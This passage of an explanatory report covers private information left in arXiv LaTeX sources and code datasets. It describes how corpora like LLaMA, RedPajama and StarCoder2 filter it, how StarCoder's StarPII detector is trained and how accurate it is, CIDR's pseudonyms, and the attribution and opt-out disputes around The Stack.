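| Disputes between co-authors | 3,283 |
| Network identifiers | 106 |
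| Passwords and similar secrets | 47 |

Dubniczky and colleagues add these up to 13,806 "detections", but their breakdown shows that each paper counts only once per row, so a paper with fifty comments about people adds no more to the total than a paper with one. Pennekamp and colleagues counted every comment, which explains some of the gap between 13,806 and the 4 million sensitive comments estimated for the whole archive.

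Dubniczky and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-72B after comparing 25 models on 300 invented snippets mixed into real comments. It found all 44 snippets with personal information but wrongly marked 11 others, a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 80 per cent. Its precision on the full sample could be lower, because real comments contain personal information less often than the invented snippets did. The researchers checked every password and network identifier by hand, but only about a tenth of the findings in the three largest groups, and they give no error rate for those. The 10 per cent figure is therefore approximate.

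The search was also cheap. Downloading the papers cost $37 and running the model about $50, so almost anyone could repeat it.

Apruzzese and Fass (2026), in *X-raying the arXiv*, relied more on human readers. They collected about 600,000 papers from the first four months of each year from 2015 to 2025, and found that 27 per cent of the data was unnecessary for producing the PDFs. Two researchers then read all the leftover material in 200 randomly chosen papers from 2025 and judged 40 of the papers problematic, so the true share for the period is probably between 15 and 26 per cent.

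Sixteen of the 40 contained exchanges between authors, and six leaked private data or documents. Another six contained long passages in a language other than English, and machine translations of these almost exactly matched the published text. Those comments suggest which language the authors think and write in, which an English paper would not show. In a wider search, the pair found cover letters, replies to referees, a letter of recommendation and a thesis that its university had not yet released.

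Apruzzese and Fass found exchanges between authors in 8 per cent of the papers they read, while Qwen2.5-72B found conversation in 72 per cent of those that Pennekamp and colleagues classified. The model's category included any informal note, but Apruzzese and Fass marked only what they would not have wanted to publish themselves. Together, the studies suggest that most papers with comments contain some informal remarks, and that perhaps one paper in ten or one in five contains something its authors might regret.

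### Do authors know, and can they clean their files?

Many authors don't realise that arXiv publishes their source. Pennekamp and colleagues wrote to 2,660 authors whose files contained open Google Docs links or credentials such as passwords, and 112 of them completed a survey. Only 41 per cent of respondents said they had known that their source files were available and what this implied. 43 per cent agreed that the exposed information was sensitive, and 21 per cent were sure that their files contained nothing sensitive. Their answers are not typical of authors in general, because the researchers contacted only people with a serious leak and told them about it just before asking.

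Apruzzese and Fass got a similar response from a different group. They sent 161 emails and received 35 replies. In 27 of these, the authors said they had not meant to publish all their source files, while two said they had.

The two teams disagree about whether an author can undo the mistake by uploading a new version. Apruzzese and Fass write that the new version overwrites the old source, and they told authors so. Pennekamp and colleagues report that the old source remains available, and they downloaded it for a large number of papers. The second account is more convincing. Apruzzese and Fass worked from arXiv's bulk copy, which has only one version of each paper, and this may have misled them. Seven authors told Pennekamp and colleagues that they had uploaded a cleaned version without realising that the earlier one was still public.

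Authors can clean their files before they submit. The best-known tool is Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner, which arXiv has recommended since 2019. It finds comments and unneeded files by searching for patterns in the text, so it can miss hidden text or delete something the paper needs. Pennekamp and colleagues ran the tool on 2.3 million papers. It reduced the hidden material in 91 per cent of them, but in 19 per cent it caused a failure or changed the printed result. None of the existing tools they compared passed all of their tests for hidden text, and none removed metadata.

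They wrote a replacement called ALC-NG. It records which files LaTeX opens while producing the PDF and deletes the rest, strips metadata with a separate program, and finds comments by parsing the text. In tests it reduced hidden material in 98 per cent of papers. Only 87 per cent of papers produced exactly the same pages after cleaning, so authors still need to check the result.

In the survey, 28 per cent of authors had heard of at least one of these tools and 11 per cent used one regularly. Dubniczky and colleagues found that 4.6 per cent of papers had no comments in their LaTeX files, and that papers from large companies such as Google, Intel and NVIDIA were over-represented in this group. Company rules about publication may be the reason.

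arXiv itself leaves the job to authors. Its help pages advise them to remove embarrassing comments, and since 2025 its submission system has asked about some unneeded files, with no clear effect so far. When Apruzzese and Fass asked whether arXiv would warn existing authors, it replied in January 2026 that it had no plans to contact them en masse.

### What survives when developers prepare papers for training

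Much of this never reaches a language model, because developers choose which files to use and cut parts of them before training. A corpus made only from LaTeX text leaves out spreadsheets, file times and photographs, along with the GPS coordinates in photographs, which are among the most serious leaks.

*LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's general language model of that name, reports that its developers took LaTeX files from arXiv and removed the comments, the bibliography, and everything before the first section heading. They also replaced author-defined commands with the text those commands stand for. The resulting papers made up 2.5 per cent of the training mix, or about 35 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens.

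A longer version of Vosk's fictitious paper shows what this does:

```
\author{Mirela Vosk\thanks{mirela.vosk@example.org}}
\maketitle
\section{Introduction}
% JT: referee 2 is obviously Harbin. Cite him
Harbin first measured this drift \cite{harbin2014drift}.
\section*{Acknowledgements}
We thank Tobias Renn for the loan of the sensor. M.V. thanks
her mother for looking after Leo during the final measurements.
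\bibliography{refs}
```

After the cuts, the model would train on this:

```
\section{Introduction}
Harbin first measured this drift \cite{harbin2014drift}.
\section*{Acknowledgements}
We thank Tobias Renn for the loan of the sensor. M.V. thanks
her mother for looking after Leo during the final measurements.
```

The cuts have removed the name and address that Vosk wanted readers to have, along with her remark about the referee, which she didn't want them to see. Leo's name is still in the text, and Harbin's surname appears twice because authors often label a source with the surname and year.

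The LLaMA developers say that they expanded authors' personal LaTeX commands to make papers more consistent. Privacy does not seem to have been the purpose, since *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also reviews how other developers prepared theirs, lists no handling of personal information for LLaMA. Expanding the commands may also have accidentally removed a trace of authorship. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) used such commands, which disappear when expanded, to work out who had written what in 1.6 million LaTeX files.

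Removing comments matters because they add up to a lot of text. After Dubniczky and colleagues removed repeats and formatting from the comments in their 100,000 papers, just under 275 million tokens remained. At the same rate, all of arXiv would have between 7 and 8 billion tokens of comments, about a fifth of the amount of arXiv text that LLaMA trained on. Most would be old drafts, but they would include the millions of remarks between co-authors.

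A filter also has to recognise what counts as a comment. In the study by Pennekamp and colleagues, about 70 per cent of comments were ordinary lines marked with a percent sign. Roughly 24 per cent took other forms, including special comment blocks (15 per cent) and commands that discard their contents, like Tannick's `\jt` (8.8 per cent). A developer who deletes only what follows a percent sign would leave these in the training text, where a model processes them like any other sentence.

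RedPajama's developers aimed to reproduce LLaMA's training data, so they probably made much the same cuts, but that is unconfirmed. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues took arXiv papers from RedPajama and removed comments, bibliographies and preambles (the set-up lines at the start of a LaTeX file). They then redacted only email addresses from the papers, although they had used StarPII to redact names in source code. A model could therefore learn from a paper that Tobias Renn lent Vosk a sensor, even though StarPII might have removed his name from a program.

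PDFs don't contain LaTeX comments, so a developer who extracts text from PDFs instead of LaTeX source avoids the private remarks in those comments. The extracted text still includes the author block, acknowledgements and bibliography unless someone removes them.

Choosing papers by licence doesn't solve this either. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) limited the 8-terabyte dataset in *The Common Pile v0.1* to public-domain and openly licensed text. An open licence lets developers copy a paper, but the people thanked in it never agreed to the licence.

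The table compares the corpora whose treatment of arXiv papers is at least partly known. A question mark means the treatment is not established. The table omits The Common Pile, Dolma 3 (a later corpus in the Dolma series), and the collection behind Galactica, Meta's 2022 science model, because they would have a question mark in every row.

| Trace in an arXiv paper | LLaMA | RedPajama | StarCoder2 |
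|---|---|---|---|
| Names and affiliations in the author block | Cut | Probably cut | Probably cut |
| Email addresses in the author block | Cut | Probably cut | Cut or redacted |
| Email addresses elsewhere in the text | ? | ? | Redacted where found |
| Bibliography | Cut | Probably cut | Cut |
| Comments after a percent sign | Cut | Probably cut | Cut |
| Text hidden in other ways | ? | ? | ? |
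| Names in the main text and acknowledgements | Kept | Probably kept | Kept |
| Locations in photographs | Absent | Probably absent | Absent |

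## How does StarCoder's detection of personal information work, and what does it miss?

Before training StarCoder, BigCode ran its source code data through a detector and replaced the names, email addresses, keys, passwords and IP addresses that the detector found. It did this before training because a trained model might reproduce private data, such as a password together with the email address it belongs to, and removing that data from the weights afterwards is difficult (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023, *The BigCode Project Governance Card*).

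### SantaCoder's search patterns

BigCode first tried redaction on the training data for SantaCoder, a small code model it released in December 2022. The team searched only for email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys, and left names, usernames and passwords for later.

For email addresses, the team used a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text. A simplified one looks like this:

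```
[\w.-]+@[\w.-]+\.[a-z]{2,}
```

The email pattern matches a run of letters, digits, underscores, dots or hyphens, then an @ sign, another such run, a dot, and at least two letters. The team replaced each match with five random characters followed by `@example.com`, so an address might become `kqwze@example.com`.

IP addresses needed extra rules because four numbers separated by dots can also be a software version. The team ignored matches made of four single digits, such as 2.4.1.0, unless the word "dns" or "server" appeared within 100 characters. They also kept private addresses, which work only inside a local network, and the addresses of popular DNS servers, which computers use to look up websites. They did not consider either kind sensitive.

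Secret keys have no common format. The team looked for them with detect-secrets, an open-source tool that combines patterns for the keys of well-known services with a measure of randomness called entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of a string's characters that are the character c. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, while a long random key scores high. File paths and web addresses sometimes scored high too, so the team added a second program that accepts only gibberish. Hashes, which software computes from files to identify them, also look like gibberish but aren't secret, so the team filtered them out by their length and by nearby words such as "sha". To avoid damaging files full of hashes, they removed no keys from any file that had "sha" or "hash" on more than 2 per cent of its lines, so a real key in such a file would have stayed in the training data.

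Twelve BigCode members annotated 400 files to test these filters. The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 keys. Precision and recall were above 90 per cent for email addresses and above 80 per cent for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80 per cent but recall was only slightly above 50 per cent, so the filters missed nearly half of them.

Even these results may be too favourable. The team had used similar patterns to choose the 400 files, and later ran the detection tools on them to help correct the annotations. An address in a format the patterns couldn't match was therefore less likely to be in the test.

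The team then ran the filters on about 64 million Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack. The filters detected 8.5 million items in 3.6 million files, or 5.7 per cent of the files. A typical affected file had one item, but one in a thousand of the affected Python files had about 135 or more. Some of the files with very high counts stored lists of email addresses.

Elazar and colleagues estimated that The Stack contains about 8.8 million email and IP addresses. SantaCoder's filters found almost as many items in less than an eighth as many files. Some of those items were keys or false alarms, but the difference in frequency is large enough to suggest that their estimate misses many real addresses.

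### Training a detector

No search pattern can find names reliably, because a name can be almost any word. According to Hughes and colleagues, commercial software for detecting personal information didn't work well enough on code either. Li and colleagues therefore trained their own detector for StarCoder.

They began with StarEncoder, a neural network with about 125 million parameters. StarCoder predicts each token from the text before it, but StarEncoder uses the text on both sides. This helps with names, since the words after "Renn" may show whether it is a person or a variable. The researchers hid 15 per cent of the tokens in each code sample and trained StarEncoder to fill them in. They also gave it pairs of code snippets and trained it to tell whether both came from the same file. This training covered

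100,000 steps × 4,096 sequences × 1,024 tokens ≈ 400 billion tokens

and took about two days on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). At this stage, StarEncoder had learned how code and comments usually look, but nobody had told it which parts were personal.

Li and colleagues then used the files that crowd-workers had annotated. They added a small layer that converts StarEncoder's output for a token, a list of numbers h, into a probability for each possible label k. Leaving out constant terms, the usual formula is:

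p(k | token) = exp(wₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Each token could be labeled as a name, email address, key, password, IP address or username, or have no label. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the annotators' label for each token more likely. In the invented comment `# Ask Tobias Renn`, for example, "Ask" should have no label and "Tobias Renn" should be labeled as a name. The researchers used 7,878 files for training and kept 4,000 for testing.

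The detector was poor at recognising licence headers, so BigCode merged each subtype into its main type in the training data, and a name in a licence header counts as a name. The totals are consistent with this, since the two sets contain 5,145 names, far more than the 2,795 that crowd-workers had marked outside licence headers. The detector is therefore supposed to find Vosk's name in her copyright line as it would anywhere else.

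The first version did worst on keys and usernames, with F1 scores of about 57 and 59 per cent. Li and colleagues attributed the low score for keys to a lack of examples, because crowd-workers had marked only 308. Passwords had scored 73 per cent. To improve the results for keys and passwords, they added pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a model instead of a person. Two encoder models trained on SantaCoder's 400 files labelled another 18,000 files. Li and colleagues kept a label if the models' average confidence was at least 0.5, or 0.6 for names and usernames.

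Many of the keys and passwords labelled in this way were still wrong. The researchers kept only those with a trigger word, such as "key", "auth" or "pwd", in the 100 characters before them. Suppose that the two invented lines below come from different files. The filter would keep the key in the first line, and it would drop the key in the second unless a trigger word appeared shortly before that line:

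```
api_key = "x9Qf27LmTz04RbWk"
connect("x9Qf27LmTz04RbWk")
```

StarCoder's developers trained StarEncoder first on the pseudo-labelled files, then on the human-labelled files. Recall for keys rose from 53 to 81 per cent, and precision for passwords from 59 to 71 per cent. The trigger-word filter may have made the detector worse at finding keys without a trigger word nearby, though the human-labelled files would have corrected some of this.

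The finished detector is StarPII. Here is an invented comment before and after redaction:

```
# Ask Tobias Renn (tobias.renn@example.org) or @trenn about this
# Ask <NAME> (<EMAIL>) or @trenn about this
```

Renn's handle stays in the second line because StarCoder's redaction did not cover usernames.

### How accurate is StarPII?

The table compares the detector's results on the 4,000 test files with those of SantaCoder's search patterns, which cover only three of the six types.

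| Type | StarPII precision | StarPII recall | StarPII F1 | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | Patterns: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 97.73% | 98.94% | 98.15% | 96.20% | 97.47% | 96.83% |
| IP address | 90.10% | 93.86% | 91.94% | 71.29% | 87.71% | 78.65% |
| Key | 62.38% | 80.81% | 70.41% | 3.62% | 49.15% | 6.74% |
| Name | 86.45% | 97.38% | 91.59% | – | – | – |
| Password | 70.94% | 95.96% | 81.57% | – | – | – |
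| Username | 52.20% | 74.81% | 61.49% | – | – | – |

One figure in the first row is probably a misprint. Precision of 97.73 per cent and recall of 98.94 per cent would give an F1 score of 98.33 per cent, not the published 98.15. A precision of 97.37 per cent would give 98.15, so two digits may have been swapped.

Hughes and colleagues report an overall F1 score of 90 per cent for the detector, StarPII, but its performance varies widely by type. It finds nearly all email addresses but misses almost one key in five.

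The search pattern detected email addresses nearly as well as the trained model did. But Li and colleagues had improved the pattern after seeing its mistakes on this same test, which raised its F1 score from 81.8 to 96.83 per cent, so it might do worse on new files. The model had a much bigger advantage with keys, where only about one in 28 of the strings flagged by the older method was real.

Even high recall leaves many items in a large corpus. If a corpus has a million email addresses and the detector finds 98.94 per cent of them, the number left is

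1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9894) = 10,600

The same calculation leaves about 26,000 of a million names, 40,000 passwords, 61,000 IP addresses and 192,000 keys.

### Why test results may not hold for a whole corpus

Some of the uncertainty is sampling error. The test files contained 1,742 email addresses, which narrows the estimate of missed addresses to roughly 7,000 to 17,000 per million. They contained only 118 keys, so the true recall for keys could plausibly be from 73 to 87 per cent. Both ranges assume that the test items are a random sample, which they are not.

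As with SantaCoder's test, the choice of files probably inflates the results. Search tools chose more than half of the annotated files, so the test favours the kinds of item those tools could already recognise. Email addresses in unusual forms, such as "mirela dot vosk at example dot org", may be more common in the corpus than in the test.

Measured recall also depends on the annotators, because the test can't count names they overlooked. The crowd-workers found only about 89 per cent of names. If StarPII found 97.38 per cent of those and none of the rest, its true recall would be about 87 per cent. It probably found some of the overlooked names, so its true recall should be higher.

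False alarms are probably a bigger problem in the full corpus, where personal information is rarer. Suppose a set of test files contains 100 real names. At the published rates, StarPII would find about 97 of them and wrongly mark about 15 other strings. If the same number of ordinary files contained only 10 real names but produced as many false alarms, StarPII would still find nearly all the names, but its precision would fall from 86 to about 39 per cent. The figure of 10 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how common names are in The Stack.

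Test results for key detection can carry over badly to other files. SantaCoder's method for finding keys had a precision of almost 80 per cent on the first 400 files but below 4 per cent on StarCoder's test files. Li and colleagues found that detect-secrets produced many false alarms in some programming languages, especially Go and C#.

Li and colleagues removed non-English GitHub issues because they needed to do so to redact names accurately. They did not apply this filter to source files, where programmers write comments in many languages. StarPII may therefore miss more names in, say, Turkish or Vietnamese comments than the overall figures suggest.

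### Exceptions and placeholders

Before using StarPII on the full dataset, Li and colleagues added rules to reduce false alarms. They ignored any detected secret shorter than four characters, and any key that was shorter than nine characters or wasn't gibberish. They also ignored IP addresses that were invalid, were private, or belonged to popular DNS servers.

The most important rule is that the researchers redacted a name only if it contained a space, so first names and surnames on their own stayed in the training data. Chinese and Japanese names written in their own scripts usually have no spaces, so most of them would have stayed too. The published recall of 97.38 per cent appears to describe the detector without this rule, so the recall of the complete process must be lower if the test files contained any single-word names.

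Vosk's invented file shows the effect. If StarPII labelled everything correctly, the file would look like this after redaction:

```
# Copyright (c) 2019 <NAME> <<EMAIL>>
# SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT

# TODO(jtannick): Tobias says the sensor drifts after lunch
CACHE = "/home/mvosk/thesis/cache"  # sorry, only works on my laptop
```

The redaction removed the name and address that Vosk chose to publish. It left her login name, her colleague's handle, and the first name of Tobias, who never signed anything. In Vosk's commit message, the rule would also leave Leo's name next to the remark that he had been ill all week.

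The researchers replaced keys with `<KEY>` and passwords with `<PASSWORD>`. They replaced IP addresses with one of five made-up private addresses, so that the code would still contain an address in the right format.

Running the detector on 815 gigabytes of data took 800 GPU-hours, about a quarter of one per cent of the 320,256 GPU-hours used to train StarCoderBase. At the same speed, processing the 15.9 terabytes in the training edition of The Stack v3 would take around 16,000 GPU-hours.

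Damage to the code could be a bigger problem. In the test, about three in ten of the strings that StarPII marked as passwords were something else, and replacing an ordinary value with `<PASSWORD>` makes a program a worse example to learn from. SantaCoder's experiments do not show how much this affects a model's coding ability, because the team trained every model on redacted data.

### What happens to usernames?

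StarPII can label usernames, but its precision is 52 per cent, so nearly half of the strings it labels as usernames are not usernames. It often mistook parts of file paths for usernames, as well as decorators, which are instructions such as `@property` that Python programmers place above a function. Li and colleagues think this happened because they had annotated usernames inside social media links. Adding pseudo-labels hardly helped, so they excluded usernames from the redaction of code.

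Participants in GitHub conversations were easier to anonymize because each message comes with its author's username. Li and colleagues gave each participant a numbered label and redacted their usernames wherever they appeared in the messages. The numbering starts from zero, so `username_1` is the second person in the thread.

StarCoder's preprocessing didn't hide the usernames of people who were mentioned in a thread but never posted in it. Suppose `mvosk` opens an issue and writes "@jtannick, did @trenn change the sensor?", and `jtannick` replies. The preprocessing would hide `mvosk` and `jtannick` but keep `@trenn`, because `trenn` never posted.

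For the other personal information in issues, Li and colleagues used StarPII only to find names. They used search patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and keys, even though patterns found only about half the keys in their own test. Neither method seems to have covered passwords.

Lozhkov and colleagues extended StarPII to more kinds of text for StarCoder2:

| Source | What they redacted |
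|---|---|
| Source code and notebooks | The types covered by StarPII |
| Issues, pull requests and Stack Overflow | The same types, plus participants' usernames |
| Documentation and mathematical web pages | Names, keys and email addresses |
| arXiv papers | Email addresses |
| Wikipedia and small maths and coding datasets | Nothing |

The StarCoder2 paper contradicts itself about whether usernames in source code were redacted. It lists usernames among the items that StarPII redacted there, but also says the developers did not change StarCoder's redaction method, which left usernames alone. Its summary of the processing steps mentions usernames only for conversations. Most likely, the developers replaced the usernames of conversation participants and left those in source code, so a handle in a TODO note would have stayed in StarCoder2's training data.

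The page for The Stack v3 supports this reading. Hugging Face says there that it used the same model and filtering as for version 2, and it lists names, email addresses, keys, passwords and IP addresses, but not usernames.

### Owners' handles in repository paths

Hugging Face ran StarPII on the contents of files, but a repository's path is in a separate field. The path can therefore put a handle back into text after StarPII has removed the name. In version 3, the path of Vosk's project would be `mvosk/sensor-drift`.

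Whether a model learns from the path depends on how the developer prepares the training text. In Hugging Face's online discussion of version 2, one of StarCoder2's developers posted a short program that puts this text together. It shuffles the files in a repository and, in half of all cases, puts the repository's name at the start and each file's path before its contents. Assuming the names have the same format as in version 3, and leaving out the special markers, the training text for Vosk's project would begin like this:

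```
mvosk/sensor-drift
src/drift.py
# Copyright (c) 2019 <NAME> <<EMAIL>>
```

StarPII has removed Vosk's name from the third line, but her handle is still on the first. If she uses the same handle on other sites, anyone who sees it can probably find her name.

The model can also learn to associate the handle with the code that follows. This association weakens in large repositories, because StarCoder2 processed about 4,000 tokens at a time for most of its training and about 16,000 in a final stage. Files further into the repository would appear without the handle unless their own text contained it. A developer who wants a model to learn less about individual programmers could leave out the repository names.

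### Redacted and unredacted copies

Version 3 of The Stack probably has many of the same gaps as its predecessor because it uses the same detector. Hugging Face warns that email addresses, IP addresses and keys may remain, but gives no new test results on its page. StarPII was trained on code collected by 2022, while version 3 includes code up to August 2025. Services launched in between may use key formats that were not in its training data.

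Hugging Face tells users of the full, unredacted edition of The Stack that they are responsible for redacting any data they use. Users of version 2 were in much the same position, since it originally gave them identifiers for files in the Software Heritage archive instead of the files' contents. StarCoder2's developers removed personal information from their own training copy, but the archive's originals still contain it. So a model trained on The Stack may or may not have been trained on redacted data.

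Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked keys, found 51,571 different keys that still worked in The Stack and its copies, according to Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*. The company searched public datasets and tested each key with the service that had issued it. This method produces very few false alarms, since a key that opens an account must be real, but it doesn't count expired keys, which a model could also memorise.

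If StarPII had processed every copy and missed 19 per cent of these keys, about 9,900 working keys would have remained. This figure only illustrates the effect of StarPII's recall, because the search combined redacted and unredacted datasets and so didn't measure StarPII's performance.

### CIDR's pseudonyms

*CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a more recent dataset that uses a different method. It contains 4,687 private repositories that companies contributed for research, with their full Git histories. These histories record each commit's author, so Savenkov's team needed to hide people's identities while still showing which commits came from the same person.

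Their software replaces each name or address with a pseudonym that it calculates from the original:

pseudonym = first 12 characters of HMAC-SHA256(salt, original)

HMAC-SHA256 is a function that turns text into a string that looks random. It always gives the same result for the same text and the same salt, a secret value that the team doesn't publish. Without the salt, an outsider can't run a list of likely names through the function and look for matches. The author line from Vosk's invented commit might become:

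```
author Person_4e1b90c7a25d <author_9c07f3d81b6e@example.invalid> 1552084920 +0100
```

StarCoder replaced every name in code with the same `<NAME>` and kept its numbered usernames consistent only within one conversation. In CIDR, an author keeps the same pseudonym across hundreds of commits, so researchers can still study how one person works over several years. The software leaves the date and time zone in the example unchanged because they aren't on its list of things to replace.

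Each pseudonym is tied to a particular piece of text rather than to a person, so "Mirela Vosk" and "M. Vosk" would receive different pseudonyms. Someone who has used several names in Git would therefore look like several people.

In code files, CIDR also limits its search to comments and strings (text in quotation marks), leaving the names of functions and variables alone. A false alarm is therefore much less likely to break the program than with StarPII, which can mark text anywhere in a file, but a function called `vosk_drift_correction` keeps its author's surname. CIDR searches all the text in configuration files and documentation.

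CIDR's software detects personal information using search patterns, a program that looks for secrets, lists of sensitive terms supplied by the companies, and a language model that recognises names in several languages. Savenkov reports an F1 score of about 90 per cent for the language model. The model is general-purpose, so it may do worse on programmers' comments than on ordinary prose.

At the end, the software searches again and withholds any repository in which it still finds a secret or serious personal information. This second search catches failed replacements but could easily miss a name that the language model overlooked the first time.

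The team checked old versions of files less thoroughly because running the language model and the secret-finding program on every version in a repository's history would have taken too much computing power. For these versions, it used only patterns, rules for internal network addresses, and the companies' lists. A name that a programmer deleted from a comment in 2015 could therefore remain in the history, even if the language model would have caught it in the current file.

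Savenkov warns that a distinctive coding style could also reveal which company a repository came from, and the software does nothing to prevent this. If style can identify individuals too, recognising Vosk in one commit would link her to every other commit under the same stable pseudonym.

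## Should authors' names be removed when licences require credit?

In an invented example, Mirela Vosk's source file carries the MIT licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, copy, change or sell her code, provided that her copyright notice and the licence text "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". StarCoder's developers replaced names like hers with `<NAME>` to protect privacy, which also removed credit that many licences require.

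### Why BigCode redacted names in licence headers

According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode kept only code whose licence had no attribution clause, since nobody could guarantee that a model would credit the right programmer. That can't be quite accurate, because the same document tells users of The Stack to obey any attribution clause in a licence. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the dataset's discussion page, Cirr also objected that The Stack contained MIT and Apache code without the required licence texts.

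Li and colleagues had a reason to keep names in licence headers, since authors usually put them there voluntarily to get credit. But their detector couldn't recognise headers, so they had to treat all names alike. Redacting too many names was safer than redacting too few, because a developer can look up a missing credit later but can't reliably remove a private name from a trained model.

### Would leaving the names in give authors credit?

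Credit is often all that open-source programmers receive for their work, and the people named in headers chose to publish their names. A redacted file is still a copy of the original, so it arguably still needs its notice. Lozhkov and colleagues also dropped most plain-text files from StarCoder2's training data, keeping only those with names such as "readme", "notes" or "requirements". This rule would have excluded a plain-text file called LICENSE, so for many projects the training data probably contained neither the author's name nor the licence.

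However, a name in the training text doesn't make a model give credit. StarCoder might learn that "Mirela Vosk" often follows "Copyright (c) 2019", but nothing in its training would make it print her name whenever it reused her function. It might also print her name above code she didn't write. The notice would appear with her code only if the model copied the file from the header down. Leaving her name in would therefore risk the model memorising it and would rarely get her credited.

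### Keeping the credit in a separate record

A dataset can remove a name from the text and still record where the text came from. A record for Vosk's file might look like this:

```
content:            # Copyright (c) 2019 <NAME> <<EMAIL>>
repo_path:          mvosk/sensor-drift
commit_id:          5d0e7b41...
detected_licenses:  MIT
copyright_notice:   Copyright (c) 2019 Mirela Vosk
```

The training edition of The Stack v3 has the first four fields but not the last. Someone who wants to credit Vosk has to follow the path to GitHub and find her name there, which won't work if she has deleted the repository. The path may also lead to someone who only copied the file. The full edition helps a little because it lists every repository that contains an identical file.

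BigCode also built a search tool for people who use StarCoder's output. It first checks quickly whether the output matches the training data, then searches an index for the most likely source files and shows where they came from. The output stage is a sensible place to deal with attribution. Li and colleagues cite legal scholars who think training is most likely to count as fair use, an exception in American copyright law, when a model's output is unlike any copyrighted text it trained on. When the output does closely match someone's file, users can find out through the tool and add the credit.

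But the user has to run the search and act on the result, and The Stack's terms likewise make users responsible for complying with each file's licence. In *Legal issue(s)*, another complaint on the discussion pages, arborelia argues that the dataset's publishers are already breaking the licences by distributing copies without the required notices. This objection is strong, at least for a redacted edition. Adding a field for the copyright notice would largely address it.

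Storing Vosk's handle and name in separate fields from the code lets a developer train a model on the code without also training it on her name. The dataset still wouldn't be anonymous, because those fields would be part of it.

### How the opt-out works

Removing the whole repository avoids the choice between credit and privacy. BigCode's website *Am I in The Stack?* lets programmers enter a GitHub username and see which of that user's repositories are in each version of the dataset. It also drafts a removal request, which the programmer posts on GitHub. The request can cover particular repositories or everything, including commits, issues and Stack Overflow posts.

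BigCode checks that the account making the request owns the repositories, then removes them from the next release. It stores the request so that the code stays out of later releases. A programmer who wants privacy therefore has to post a request under their own username and let BigCode keep it. People without a repository of their own can email BigCode about personal data. Tobias Renn, whom Vosk mentions in a comment, would have to email.

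The 44 people who opted out before StarCoder's training probably all did so within about four months of The Stack's first release in October 2022. BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. But BigCode found them through research organisations and open-data events, so they may have been friendlier to the project than most programmers. Neither figure is strong evidence of how the millions of people who had never heard of the dataset would feel about it.

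Some of those who opted out thought that BigCode should have asked first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Others thought their code was too poor to learn from, or worried about personal information in it. Some feared that people might trace a model's output back to them and hold them legally liable, so credit was a risk for them.

### How BigCode has handled requests

By late 2024, a commenter in *Opt-out form*, a thread on The Stack's discussion page, had counted more than 1,700 requests on GitHub. The count is unofficial, but it suggests that interest had grown considerably since StarCoder. The commenter added that BigCode did not seem to have acted on even the earliest requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, AverseABFun complained that one request had been pending for over a year.

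BigCode's release notes show that it did act on some requests:

| Release | Covers requests received up to | Time since previous cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | 15 November 2022 | – |
| v1.2 | 9 February 2023 | 3 months |
| v2.0.1 | 20 October 2023 | 8 months |
| v2.1.0 | 9 April 2024 | 6 months |

BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months but warned that the schedule might change. It also promised to stop distributing the dataset in its current form if it could no longer maintain it. In June 2026, the page for BigCode's *the-stack-v2* still described the dataset as "regularly updated to enact validated data removal requests", but its list of releases ended with v2.1.0. Anyone who opted out after April 2024 had to wait for version 3.

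Even a prompt update doesn't remove every copy. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode relies on them to replace their copies, as the terms require. If someone else has copied Vosk's code into another repository, that copy stays in the dataset after she opts out. In version 3, removing Vosk's file could lead Hugging Face to keep someone else's near-identical copy instead.

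### Complaints about version 2

BigCode included unlicensed code in version 2, and many of the complaints concerned this code, since copyright law normally reserves all rights to the author unless the author grants permission. Lozhkov and colleagues did leave out code under copyleft licences, which let people reuse code only if they share the result on the same terms. They excluded it because they were unsure how copyleft programmers felt about training and because there was relatively little of this code.

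BigCode had a practical reason to want more code. Synced (2022) quotes BigCode's early finding that a model trained only on permissively licensed code could match Codex and CodeGen, two well-known code models of the time. Training on code under all licences, however, gave much better results.

In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, the owner of an unlicensed project asked Hugging Face to stop distributing the dataset until it had removed the project. Hugging Face's team replied with a link to the opt-out form, the same answer it gave Cirr. The owner had already filled in the form, and pointed out that it affected only the next release, so Hugging Face would go on distributing the code in the old one.

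In another thread, arborelia reported that BigCode had removed the code from v2.1 but was still distributing v2.0.1, and that StarCoder2 had been trained on the older version despite the rule about updating. The developers could hardly have used v2.1.0, since they published StarCoder2 before the cut-off for that release. This also shows that a late opt-out achieves little, because it doesn't change a finished model. The only reply came from a user of the dataset, who offered to leave the repository out of their own training.

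A commenter in *Opt-out form* gave the best defence of the opt-out, calling it a "great practical middle ground" compared with companies that train on public code in secret. BigCode's openness does let programmers look up their own code and object, which most model developers don't offer. A critic replied that BigCode could simply have asked permission. Another commenter noted that most open-source licences are older than the business of selling language models, so choosing one years ago was not informed consent to training. The participants suggested new licences, or a file in each repository stating whether dataset builders may use the code.

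### Who can opt out of version 3?

In July 2026, a contributor to NixOS, a free operating system, started a thread on the project's forum called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. The contributor objected that version 3 of the dataset included the project's repositories. But the repositories belonged to the NixOS organisation, so only someone with authority over its GitHub account could opt them out.

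BigCode deliberately followed GitHub's practice of letting a repository's owner decide. This makes removal requests easy to check but gives individual contributors no say. An owner can keep everyone's work in the dataset or withdraw it all, including the work of contributors who want the credit.

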